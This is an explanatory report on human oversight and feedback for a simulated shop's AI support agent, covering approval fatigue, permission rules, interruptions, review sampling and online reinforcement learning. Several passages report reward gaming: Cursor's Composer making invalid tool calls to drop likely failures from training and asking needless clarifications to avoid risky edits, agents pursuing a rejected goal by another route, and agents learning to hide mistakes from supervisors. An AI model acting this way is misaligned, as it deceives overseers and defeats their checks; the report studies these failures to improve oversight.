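Graders usually judge a step after the agent has taken it. That is too late if money has already gone to a stranger's card or the customer has read a false promise. On a live ticket, a person can prevent such mistakes by approving actions in advance, watching the agent and interrupting it, or answering when it asks for help. Reviewing finished tickets can't prevent their mistakes, but it can uncover those that nobody caught.

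### What 100 hours of reviewing can cover

Approving all 200,000 weekly steps at five seconds each would take the shop's reviewers 278 hours, and they have 100. Approving only large refunds would take 20 hours if the agent proposes 600 of them a week and each takes two minutes to check.

| Method | Can it prevent a mistake? | Weekly time | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | Yes | 278 hours | Whatever reviewers approve out of habit |
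| Approve large refunds | Yes | 20 hours for 600 refunds | Mistakes in everything else |
| Watch and interrupt | If the person is quick enough | 333 hours for all tickets, at 2 minutes each | Mistakes that look like normal work |
| Answer the agent's questions | If the agent asks in time | 20 hours for 400 questions, at 3 minutes each | Mistakes the agent doesn't notice |
| Review afterwards | No | 60 hours for 300 full records | Rare faults |

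The shop could afford to approve large refunds, answer questions and review 300 random tickets, which together take exactly 100 hours.

At $30 an hour, the refund approvals cost $600 a week. If 3% of the large refunds are wrong, at an average of $300 each, the errors add up to $5,400 a week, and the approvals pay for themselves if reviewers catch at least 11% of them. People who approve things all day may barely reach even that rate.

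### How approval turns into habit

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue": people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time.

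Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users aren't reading them.

A controlled test in the same post is better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study in which, partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used these results to justify making that check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful.

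Fatigue explains only part of this result, because most testers approved the dangerous command even early on. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited and argues that a system that asks about more actions can be less safe. At the testers' rates, asking about everything would stop 5% of dangerous actions. If reviewers saw only a short list and caught 17% of the dangerous actions on it, they would stop more than 5% overall, provided the list included at least 30% of all dangerous actions. Most would get through either way, so the shop has to make each request easier to judge as well as ask less often.

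### Choosing what needs approval

Letting users write their own approval rules doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve each action, another relied on automated review, and the third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

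The group with standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but let through about 60% of the unrequested actions, compared with about 40% when every action needed approval and 46% with automated review. People set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most decisions, and then usually approved. In this group, a person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. The three designs differed in several ways, so Yan couldn't isolate the cause. Still, the result suggests that fewer prompts don't necessarily make people read more carefully.

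The shop can settle clear cases with rules that software enforces. For example, the software could block any refund that exceeds the order total or goes to a card that isn't on the order. Refunds would then need a person's approval only when they require judgment.

A reviewer also needs context, because the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026). If the shop requires approval for refunds above $200, an agent could issue three $90 refunds on the same order without approval. The rule should apply to the total refunded per order. The approval screen should show that total, the original payment methods, the customer's photo and the relevant policy.

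Poor approval prompts also contribute to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents causing problems with users' files, and weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a command to run a setup script looks routine but can execute any code in the script.

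*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that when an action is rejected, agents often look for another way to reach the same goal, which can feel like overreach if the user objected to the goal and not just the method. For example, if a reviewer rejects a $300 refund because the customer isn't entitled to it, the agent might offer $300 in store credit instead. Reviewers should therefore give a reason when they reject an action.

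Users can also approve a whole plan before the agent starts, and Claude Code has a mode that lets them edit the plan first. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They probably think harder about plans, but the gap doesn't measure how many mistakes they catch, since users can reject a sound plan because they want something else. On the split-payment kettle ticket, a reviewer would rightly have approved the plan to refund $25 to the card and $15 to the gift card. The problem arose when the second refund failed, because the plan didn't cover that case.

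### Watching the agent and interrupting it

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

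Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the rise in interruptions as small. Even at the higher rate, users interrupt fewer than one in ten turns. The study doesn't measure how many mistakes users failed to stop.

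The comparison may also partly reflect different kinds of users. It includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of the study averaged about five a day and may have supervised the agent differently from the start. The study covers a single product, used overwhelmingly for software engineering, and Claude did the classifying, including rating how complex each task was. The study also predates August 2026, when Anthropic began making automated review the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans.

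People supervised agents less on harder tasks. In Anthropic's data from other companies' agents, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that watching an agent live can catch mistakes early, but people often can't keep up. The shop could reserve live watching for a new version's first days or for an unfamiliar type of ticket. It could also hold every refund for ten minutes before sending it to the payment processor, so that a supervisor who notices a mistake a few steps late could still cancel the payment.

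### Questions from the agent

When an agent asks for help, people know where they are needed, so nobody has to watch it all the time. In the split-payment ticket, the agent should have asked after the gift card refund failed. A colleague could then have issued the $15 by hand before the customer got a false promise.

The shop can use the same cost comparison it uses for reviews to decide when the agent should ask a question. A three-minute answer costs $1.50, so if it would prevent a $40 mistake, the agent should ask whenever it has more than about a 4% chance of being wrong. For a $300 refund, the threshold is 0.5%. These thresholds help only if the agent can estimate its own chance of error, because an agent that is confident in a wrong answer won't ask.

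Training can encourage an agent to ask questions when it is unsure. Anthropic puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and rewards it for pausing instead of making assumptions. The shop could do the same with simulated tickets that contain missing or conflicting information, such as a photo of the wrong kettle. It would also need clear tickets on which an unnecessary question lowers the reward, or the agent could learn to ask every time.

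The Claude Code study found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. In its summary, Anthropic instead says that on the most complex tasks the agent asked more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Both may be true, but Anthropic's later policy post repeats only the first comparison. Neither figure measures whether the questions were useful. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks.

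### Finding rare faults in a random sample

Approvals, interruptions and questions all concentrate on cases that already look risky to someone. A random sample of finished tickets also includes those that looked fine. If a fault occurs in a share f of tickets, the probability that it appears at least once in n random reviews is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose the agent gives 0.5% of customers, or 50 people a week, the wrong deadline for returns. The chance of seeing the error at least once is 39% in 100 reviews and 99% in 1,000. The shop's budget covers 300 reviews a week, which gives a 78% chance in one week and 95% over two.

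A fault may occur even if reviewers find no cases of it. If they find none in 1,000 tickets, the upper limit on its rate, at 95% confidence, is about 0.3%, which could mean 30 tickets a week for an agent that handles 10,000. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tickets reviewed, so 300 clean reviews give a limit of about 1%.

These calculations assume that a reviewer recognises the fault whenever it appears. If reviewers caught only 44% of cases, as the experts in *EduPanel* did, the chance of noticing the wrong deadline in 1,000 reviews would fall from 99% to 89%. The limit after 1,000 clean reviews would rise from 0.3% to about 0.7%.

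Like the audit sample, this one has to stay separate from tickets someone picked out as suspicious. The shop can combine samples from several weeks only while the agent and its tickets stay much the same.

### Learning from live signals: TAMER and COACH

When a supervisor steps in, her reaction can also help train the agent. Long before agents used language models, Knox and Stone (2009) introduced a method called TAMER in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. A person watches the agent and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The agent learns to predict how the person would rate each possible action and picks the one with the highest predicted rating.

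Human signals arrive late. In one of the tasks, a simulated car acted about every 0.15 seconds, too fast for anyone to respond to a single action. TAMER therefore spread each signal over the actions of the recent past. It assumed that the person was reacting to something between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that range equally likely. If a signal arrives just as an action ends, the credit works out as follows:

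| When the action took place | Share of the credit |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds before the signal | 0% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds | 25% |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds | 37.5% |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds | 37.5% |

People could train agents quickly with this feedback. In the computer game Tetris, the pieces fell slowly enough for trainers to judge each move, and nine trainers' agents cleared an average of about 66 lines by their third game. Agents trained with other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but learned nothing in their first 100 games or more.

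A shop supervisor watching an agent may react several steps late, depending on how fast she reads. For example, she may press "stop" at the final reply because of a payment call three steps earlier. Software can't reliably guess which step she objects to, so she should be able to mark it.

People also judge an agent relative to how it has been doing. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking over certain squares. The dog's behaviour was bad, mediocre or good in the first two rounds, and always mediocre in the third. The first step of the third round was identical in every case, but on a scale from −50 to 50, people gave it an average of +9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if mediocre and −10.8 if good.

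This creates a problem for TAMER, which treats each signal as a fixed score for an action. MacGlashan and colleagues gave a robot many rapid rewards for staying still, and later a single reward. The weaker reward lowered TAMER's score for staying still, and the robot moved away. Their method, COACH, treats a signal as an estimate of how much better or worse the action is than the agent's usual behaviour, so any praise makes the action more likely, even if it is weaker than before.

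COACH taught a wheeled robot five behaviours, each in less than two minutes, but the only trainer was one of the researchers. Shah, Halpern and colleagues later found that COACH can perform poorly even when the feedback does measure the advantage. They proposed a new version and proved that it converges (*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, 2021).

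A supervisor at the shop might react as the dog trainers did. After weeks of missed refunds, she might praise a curt reply that confirms a correct refund, then mark down the same reply once the agent handles refunds reliably. The shop should record which version of the agent she was judging, so that no one mistakes the lower rating for a worse reply.

### Turning a correction into training data

Sometimes the supervisor takes over and does the step herself. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes two ways to train the agent on this. One penalises what the agent did just before the interruption, which on the kettle ticket would discourage the false promise. The other teaches the agent to copy what the person did instead, which would encourage retrying the gift card refund.

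Both approaches can go wrong. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. People tended to step in after the robot's progress had stalled for a while. The robot's last action before they stepped in was about as good as its actions at other times, so penalising it would often have been a mistake. People's corrections were also worse than their full demonstrations of the task, and sometimes followed a different strategy from the one the robot was learning.

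Q-OIL therefore uses corrections mainly as suggestions of what to try. It adds a bonus to the reward for steps the person took, while the ordinary task reward still determines what works in the long run. It also stops the bonus from spreading back to earlier steps, because otherwise the robot could learn to repeat the behaviour that made the person take over. Teegavarapu and colleagues report 10% to 50% higher success than with competing methods, in simulation and on real robots. Nobody in the study supervised a language agent, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work at a support desk.

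The shop could make the same mistake with rescued tickets. If the supervisor fixed the gift card refund, the payment check would pass and the agent would earn full reward for a ticket it was about to get wrong. The shop should mark such tickets and score only the steps the agent took itself.

### Why silence is hard to interpret

Interruptions are a biased sample of an agent's mistakes. Suppose a supervisor watches 1,000 live tickets, 200 of which would fail without her. She interrupts 60 of those 200 (30%) and, needlessly, 16 of the 800 good ones (2%). Of the 924 tickets she leaves alone, 140 fail, or about 15%, compared with 20% of all tickets if she never stepped in. If training treated her silence as approval, it would accept 140 of the 200 bad tickets, a false accept rate of 70%.

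Her interruptions would also inflate the measured success rate. If she repaired all 60 tickets, 86% of all tickets would be resolved correctly, although the agent could have resolved only 80% by itself.

TAMER makes no update when the trainer gives no signal. Knox and Stone reasoned that the trainer might not be paying attention, or might have stopped because she was satisfied. Some later methods do learn from silence, typically using rules of thumb to decide how much it should count. *MILE* (2025) instead proposes modelling why a person chose not to step in.

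The kinds of mistakes matter as well as their number. If support supervisors behave like the people who watched the robot, they will interrupt an agent that looks up the same order four times, but more often miss a confident false promise because the ticket seems to be going well. Training on their interruptions would reduce the stalling but not the false promises.

An agent trained only to avoid interruptions could learn to fix its mistakes, but it could also learn to make them harder to notice. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) argues that interruptions alone don't fully specify a task. Its method also keeps the agent close to its earlier behaviour, which limits how far it can drift during training. However, the experiments used no human supervisors. The method would give the shop little protection if the agent already made false promises before training.

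The shop can log which tickets the supervisor had open, so that it doesn't count unwatched tickets as approved. But an open ticket doesn't prove that she was reading it. To learn how often the agent failed when she didn't step in, the shop has to check a random sample of those tickets against the full record. In this example, reviewing 100 of them would turn up about 15 failures.

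## How soon to train on new feedback

Every score and correction in the shop's records is about the version of the agent that was running at the time. Training changes the agent, so the shop has to decide how long to keep learning from feedback on versions it no longer uses. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compares several schedules. With a fixed dataset, developers collect all the feedback on the starting version and train only on that. With periodic rounds, they collect a new batch on the latest version and train again. In near-continuous training, they alternate small batches of feedback with small updates.

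### Why feedback on an old version misleads

Suppose the shop's old agent never retried a failed gift card refund, and training teaches the new one to retry. Sometimes the payment system reports an error even though the first refund went through, so the retry gives the customer $30 instead of $15. The old agent never caused a double refund, so no reviewer has scored one. A reward model trained on the old tickets has no examples to learn from, so its score for one is unreliable, and it may rate the retry highly because retrying looks thorough.

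*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) explains that a reward model learns from limited data, and its errors grow as training moves the agent away from that data. Old transcripts also go out of date. The standard formula for improving a model from rewards requires actions sampled from the current model, called on-policy data (Jain, 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*). After an update, the developer has only samples from the previous version.

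In an early demonstration, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017) trained agents to play Atari games with a reward model that learned from comparisons between video clips one or two seconds long. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, the agent for the tennis-like game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of the game's real reward, probably because the untrained agent's clips contained few winning shots.

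A program that knew the game's score made the comparisons in this test, so human error wasn't to blame. When the comparisons were spread over all of training, the Pong agent did about as well as one that learned from the real score. They didn't have to come at a constant rate. Christiano and colleagues asked for most of them early on, and roughly halved the rate each time the length of training doubled.

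### What recent comparisons found

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics and on ordinary chatbot requests. One copy of the model wrote answers while another learned from pairs of better and worse ones. They varied how often the writing copy received the learning copy's new weights:

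| New weights for the writing copy | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval (chatbot requests) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Never (fixed dataset) | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Every 100 updates | 58.9% | Too unstable |
| Every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Every update | 58.7% | 83.1% |

Most of the benefit came from replacing the fixed dataset with periodic updates. Updating after every training step instead of every ten added little, and the differences in mathematics could easily be due to chance. Periodic updates also suit agents because the copy of the model being trained can keep learning while long attempts finish.

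Every run used the same grader, so these results measure the value of fresh attempts, not of fresh judgments. Fresh attempts didn't correct the grader's faults. The reward model for chatbot requests favoured long answers, and the trained models' answers generally grew longer.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) also collected new comparisons of the latest model's answers in each of four rounds, then retrained the reward model. The reward model came closer to the true preferences each time, although the gains shrank after three rounds. Reward models did best when trained on data from all rounds, so old feedback is still useful if newer feedback covers what it misses. The trained model had only 410 million parameters, and a larger reward model stood in for human judges.

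Careless updates to a grader can be worse than none. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), simply updating the reward model during training quickly reduced its accuracy to almost chance, and the model being trained did worse than it did with a frozen reward model. Balancing the updates prevented this. A frozen grader can also stay useful longer than expected. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a reward calibrated on four other models' answers and then used unchanged to train Qwen3-1.7B. Over 100 training steps, the average reward never exceeded the model's true accuracy. The run was short, but it suggests that the shop should measure whether its grader has become less accurate before replacing it.

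Asghari and colleagues make the boldest claim for near-continuous training. Their method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the results of training on a fixed dataset of 200,000. The method also chose comparisons that the reward model was unsure about, so fresh feedback explains only part of the gain. A reward model built on a larger language model judged all the comparisons, so feedback from real people might give different results.

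### Cursor's five-hour cycle

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor trains its coding model on live use. Simulated coding environments imitate a computer well, but imitating the person who directs the agent is much harder. Cursor therefore learns from its real users, in a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer.
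2. Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The new version goes through a set of tests, including one called CursorBench.
5. If the tests reveal no significant regressions, Cursor releases the new version.

The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Even then, the rewards are noisy, and Cursor needs large batches to make progress.

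Cursor reports an A/B test of Composer 1.5 in which the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. Cursor didn't publish error ranges or sample sizes, so outsiders can't judge how much of the change was chance. It also didn't report a comparison with a slower schedule, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the five-hour cycle.

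The model also learned to exploit two faults in the reward. The simpler reward that Jain gives as an illustration for Tab, Cursor's autocomplete model, helps explain them. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Tab should therefore make no suggestion when the chance is below 25%, which is what Cursor wants from autocomplete. But on a hard task, any action that reliably earns zero can score better than an honest attempt, which would earn −0.15 on average with a 10% chance of success.

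Composer found such an action because Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this removed the examples from training and avoided the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. The shop would create the same fault if it discarded every ticket with a payment error as a technical problem.

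The other fault was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify, even when it didn't need to. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Edits would have become increasingly rare, but Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate of edits. A support agent could similarly learn to pass difficult tickets to an employee if those tickets didn't count towards its score.

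Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training because users who want real results will object. This depends on the reward capturing what users want and on users noticing the problem. A programmer can often see within an hour whether an edit works, but the customer with the split-payment kettle order gave five stars and may not notice for a week that her $15 is missing.

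Few organisations have enough traffic to copy Cursor. Its Tab feature handles over 400 million requests a day, and in 2025 Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next update. The RLinf team, which develops a software framework for reinforcement learning, reproduced the method on a small open model. It didn't have enough live users, so it had an AI judge score the suggestions (*A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, 2025). The average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, but that doesn't show that programmers would accept more suggestions. The team also notes that GRPO doesn't work on live requests, because each gets only one response.

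### A schedule for the support agent

The shop receives about 300 tickets in five hours. To detect an improvement from 80% to 84% with its cheap grader, it needs about 6,260 tickets, which take 4.4 days to arrive. On Cursor's five-hour schedule, it would release 21 versions in that time. If it split 300 tickets between two versions, it could reliably detect only a large drop in the true success rate, from 80% to about 60%. Smaller losses could go unnoticed and add up. If each of the 21 versions were half a percentage point worse than the one before, the true success rate would fall to 69.5%.

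The shop can still train quickly if it separates training from release. In the simulated copy of its systems, the agent can make eight attempts at each ticket, the refund check scores them immediately, and the agent can get new weights every few updates. Customers would get a new version only every two weeks. That leaves time to use repeat contacts to confirm a four-point gain, which takes about 8,200 tickets, or 5.7 days, plus a week for the last customers to write back.

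Airbnb's experience suggests that a support desk can work at roughly this pace. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds relevant policies and drafts replies for human support staff. In a pilot, 40 employees judged the drafts during their normal work on more than 5,000 cases, and the time needed to update the system's models fell from three months to weeks. Models trained on these judgments scored 0.713 for helpfulness, compared with 0.691 for models trained on the older kind of data. The new labels were also more consistent, so the improvement may not be due to faster updates.

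Airbnb also found that training on a mix of old and new data worked better than training on new data alone. The mix made the top search results 8% more precise on historical cases and 4% more precise on recent ones. An agent trained only on a shop's latest 300 tickets might lose skills that those tickets didn't require.

### Waiting for slow outcomes

Training quickly also changes which feedback the shop can use. Of 300 tickets, about 60 fail. At the rates assumed earlier, customers would leave about 15 ratings, most of them within minutes. About 36 of the 60 customers with failed tickets would contact the shop again within a week, but if those contacts were spread evenly, fewer than one would have arrived by the end of the five hours. If the shop counted silence as success, it would accept nearly all 60 failures by training immediately, compared with 24 if it waited a week.

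Disputed charges take even longer to show up. If a dispute arrived four weeks after the ticket, the agent would have gone through more than 130 versions, at one every five hours. By then, training might have rewarded a false promise thousands of times.

The shop should therefore mark every ticket as pending for the same length of time, until its outcome is due. If it trained on outcomes as they arrived, the early batches would contain only apparent failures, because a repeat contact is recorded as soon as it happens, while a success is recorded only after a week without one.

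The drawback of waiting is that the transcript also gets older. The shop can avoid this by using the late outcome to correct the task and the grader instead of rewarding the old attempt. Suppose a dispute reveals that a refund went to a cancelled card. The shop adds a check for cancelled cards, recreates the ticket in the simulated copy and lets the current agent try it eight times. This gives the shop new attempts to train on, using facts about the card that are still valid.

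| Feedback | When it is ready | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund check in the simulated copy | At once | Reward for training |
| Customer's rating | Within minutes | Warning sign, not a reward |
| Expert's correction | Same day | Memory, after a test |
| Repeat contact | After one week | Comparing versions |
| Disputed charge | After about a month | Fixing the check, then replaying the ticket |

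Reviewers' judgments can often wait as well. Zhao and colleagues compared about 2,000 cases labelled both during a conversation and afterwards. Timing made no significant difference to judgments about which reply was better, whether to use it, or which documents were relevant. But when staff had to record information that the system lacked, agreement with the checkers was 76.5% during the conversation and 63.9% afterwards. The shop's employees should therefore note a missing policy while handling the ticket and leave the other judgments until later.

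### Storing a correction in memory

Some corrections can't wait two weeks for a release. Databricks' case study *Agent Learning from Human Feedback (ALHF)* describes an assistant that answers questions about documents and stores experts' comments in memory. In one example, it recommends a date function that works in several database systems but not in PostgreSQL, the one its users prefer. An expert writes that answers should work in PostgreSQL. When a user later asks how to find the difference between two dates, the assistant retrieves this comment, changes its search and gives an answer for PostgreSQL.

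Databricks tested the method on new questions about its own documentation. With 32 comments, the share of answers that met the experts' expectations rose from 11.7% to nearly 80%, and a measure of completeness rose by 12 percentage points. Even four comments brought a large improvement. AI judges produced these scores, and Databricks sells the product. The test shows that a few comments can carry over to new questions, but it didn't include retraining, so it doesn't show that memory works better.

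The difficult part is deciding where a comment applies. The PostgreSQL comment should affect every database question but not a question about charts. At the shop, a note to confirm each refund on a split payment should apply to all split payments but not to an exchange with no refund. The shop can test the note on both kinds of ticket in the simulated copy before adding it to memory.

A note is better for a new fact or a rule that may change, such as a shorter deadline for returns. Retraining makes more sense for a habit that the agent keeps despite the note, such as promising money before checking the refund. After retraining, the shop should test the agent without the note to see whether the agent still needs it. Notes go out of date, so each needs a date and an owner who removes it when the policy changes.

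### Rules for release, rollback and stopping

The shop should set its release rule before it sees any results. A new version must first pass the fixed tests in the simulated copy, including the bad attempts that the refund check once wrongly passed. It can then handle a small share of live tickets. RLinf suggests starting with users who have agreed to try new models. This is a reasonable way to find obvious faults, but volunteers may differ from other customers. The comparison that decides the release needs random assignment and the full number of tickets. If the shop checked the results every five hours and stopped at the first good one, it would release many versions that looked better only by chance.

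Teams should also compare each version with one from several months earlier, using the same test tickets. Otherwise, small declines could add up unnoticed because each is too small to show in a comparison with the previous version.

A single serious harm, such as a refund to a stranger's card, is enough reason to withdraw a version, whatever its average score. To be able to go back to an earlier release, the shop has to save the weights, instructions, memory and tools of every release together. If it restored only the old weights, a bad note in memory could cause the same mistake again. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends also keeping versions of the rubrics, prompts and thresholds, because they are all part of the reward.

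After a rollback, training should restart from the last sound version. When Wolf and colleagues continued training a model that had already learned to exploit its reward model, it often failed to recover, even though the reward model had improved. Restarting from the original model in every round was the most reliable, although it lost some progress from earlier rounds.

The shop should pause training if the reward rises while the second refund check, which never affects training, stays flat or falls. Other warning signs are growing disagreement between graders and a sudden change in how often the agent does something ordinary, such as asking a question or passing a ticket to an employee. If two releases in a row fail to beat the current version, reviewers' time is probably better spent finding out which tickets still fail than on another round of training.

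## Turning inconsistent human judgments into a training signal

However often the shop trains the agent, it needs one label for each ticket, but its reviewers often give conflicting ones. Suppose the agent refuses to refund a pair of worn shoes, cites the policy and doesn't apologise. Three of five reviewers pass the ticket and two fail it. Whether the shop should train on the majority verdict depends on why the reviewers disagreed.

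### Why reviewers disagree

One reviewer may have clicked "pass" without reading. Another thought "resolved" meant the customer was satisfied, while her colleagues thought it meant the agent had followed the policy. A third didn't know about the shop's exception for shoes with a manufacturing fault. A fourth knew all the facts but believes a shop should apologise whenever it refuses a refund. The fifth had no opinion, but the form required an answer. Carelessness, unclear instructions, missing knowledge and missing opinions are faults in the data. The shop can learn something about what people want only from the disagreement about apologies.

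Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers routinely train on answers from people who have no opinion as if those answers were preferences. They searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person. In 20% of 683 such pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

In 44 of these cases, the person had rated the same reply to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as answers without an opinion and 14 as opinions formed on the spot, which depend on what the rater happens to notice. One person gave the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 points. Another gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one reading and evasive on the other. These labels are interpretations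 of whether the content gave a rater any reason to hold a stable view.

### Repeated tickets, known answers and chance agreement

The shop can detect unstable verdicts by giving reviewers some tickets twice, a few weeks apart. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time, and whose errors are random, would repeat her verdict on 82% of tickets (0.9² + 0.1²). If she repeated it on only 60%, the same calculation would put her accuracy at about 72%. Perfect consistency is weaker evidence of accuracy, because a reviewer who marks every ticket as a fail is also perfectly consistent.

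Rewording a question tests whether the answer depends on the phrasing. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one person rated a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's control systems 100, and an equivalent request with different technical wording 0. Across the equivalent pairs Ghafouri and colleagues examined, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

To measure accuracy, the shop needs tickets with known answers. It can make them in the simulated copy, where it knows whether each refund went through, but this works only for questions of fact. If five reviewers share 500 full-record reviews a week and 25 of those are known tickets, each reviewer gets 20 known tickets in four weeks. A reviewer who gets 18 right could have a true accuracy from 68% to 99%, so this test can identify a very poor reviewer but can't rank good ones.

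Neither test detects a reviewer who consistently interprets the question differently. If one reviewer reads "helpful" as "informative" and another reads it as "kind", both will give stable answers. The shop can discover the difference by asking them to explain a few of their verdicts.

The shop can also measure how often two reviewers agree, using Cohen's kappa to correct for chance. Suppose they both score 100 ordinary tickets and 100 tickets that customers have disputed:

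| | Ordinary tickets | Disputed tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 70 | 40 |
| Both fail | 10 | 40 |
| They disagree | 20 | 20 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 68% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.60 |

Each reviewer passes 80% of the ordinary tickets, so they would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.38. The same raw agreement gives a higher kappa on the disputed tickets because each reviewer passes only half of them. A low kappa can therefore partly reflect how common passes are, and it doesn't show why the reviewers disagree.

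### Majority votes and reliability weights

If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. All three are right on 51.2% of tickets, and exactly two are right on another 38.4%. But reviewing every ticket three times would cut the shop's coverage from 500 tickets a week to 167. The extra accuracy is most valuable for tickets the shop will reuse, such as those in a fixed test set.

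Voting can't remove errors that reviewers share, as with panels of AI judges. Suppose 10% of tickets mislead everyone because the review screen hides failed gift card refunds. Three reviewers who are each still 80% accurate would then reach only 87% by voting, and adding more reviewers could not raise that above 90%.

A plain vote also gives a careless reviewer as much influence as a specialist. If a reviewer's accuracy is p, the best weight for an independent vote is:

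weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A reviewer who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. Five reviewers with 60% accuracy have a combined weight of 2.03, so the 90% reviewer outweighs them. When all five disagree with her, though, she is right only 54% of the time.

That result assumes that passes and failures are equally common. At the shop, 80% of tickets succeed, which adds ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 to the total in favor of success. If the 90% reviewer fails a ticket and the other five pass it, the probability that the agent succeeded is 77%.

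The shop can estimate these accuracies without knowing any right answers, because accurate reviewers agree with each other more often. If the errors are independent and a reviewer is equally accurate on good and bad tickets, then for any two reviewers i and j:

2 × (share of tickets on which i and j agree) − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1)

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 74% of tickets, Ana and Carl on 66%, and Ben and Carl on 62%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For Ana, (2p − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so her accuracy p is 90%. The same steps give 80% for Ben and 70% for Carl.

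With many raters who each label only some items, a computer can find the accuracies by repeated estimation. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use a version of this method, which dates from 1979. It alternates between two calculations until the results stop changing:

1. Given the current probabilities of the right answers, estimate how often each rater gives each verdict when A is really better, when B is better and when they tie.
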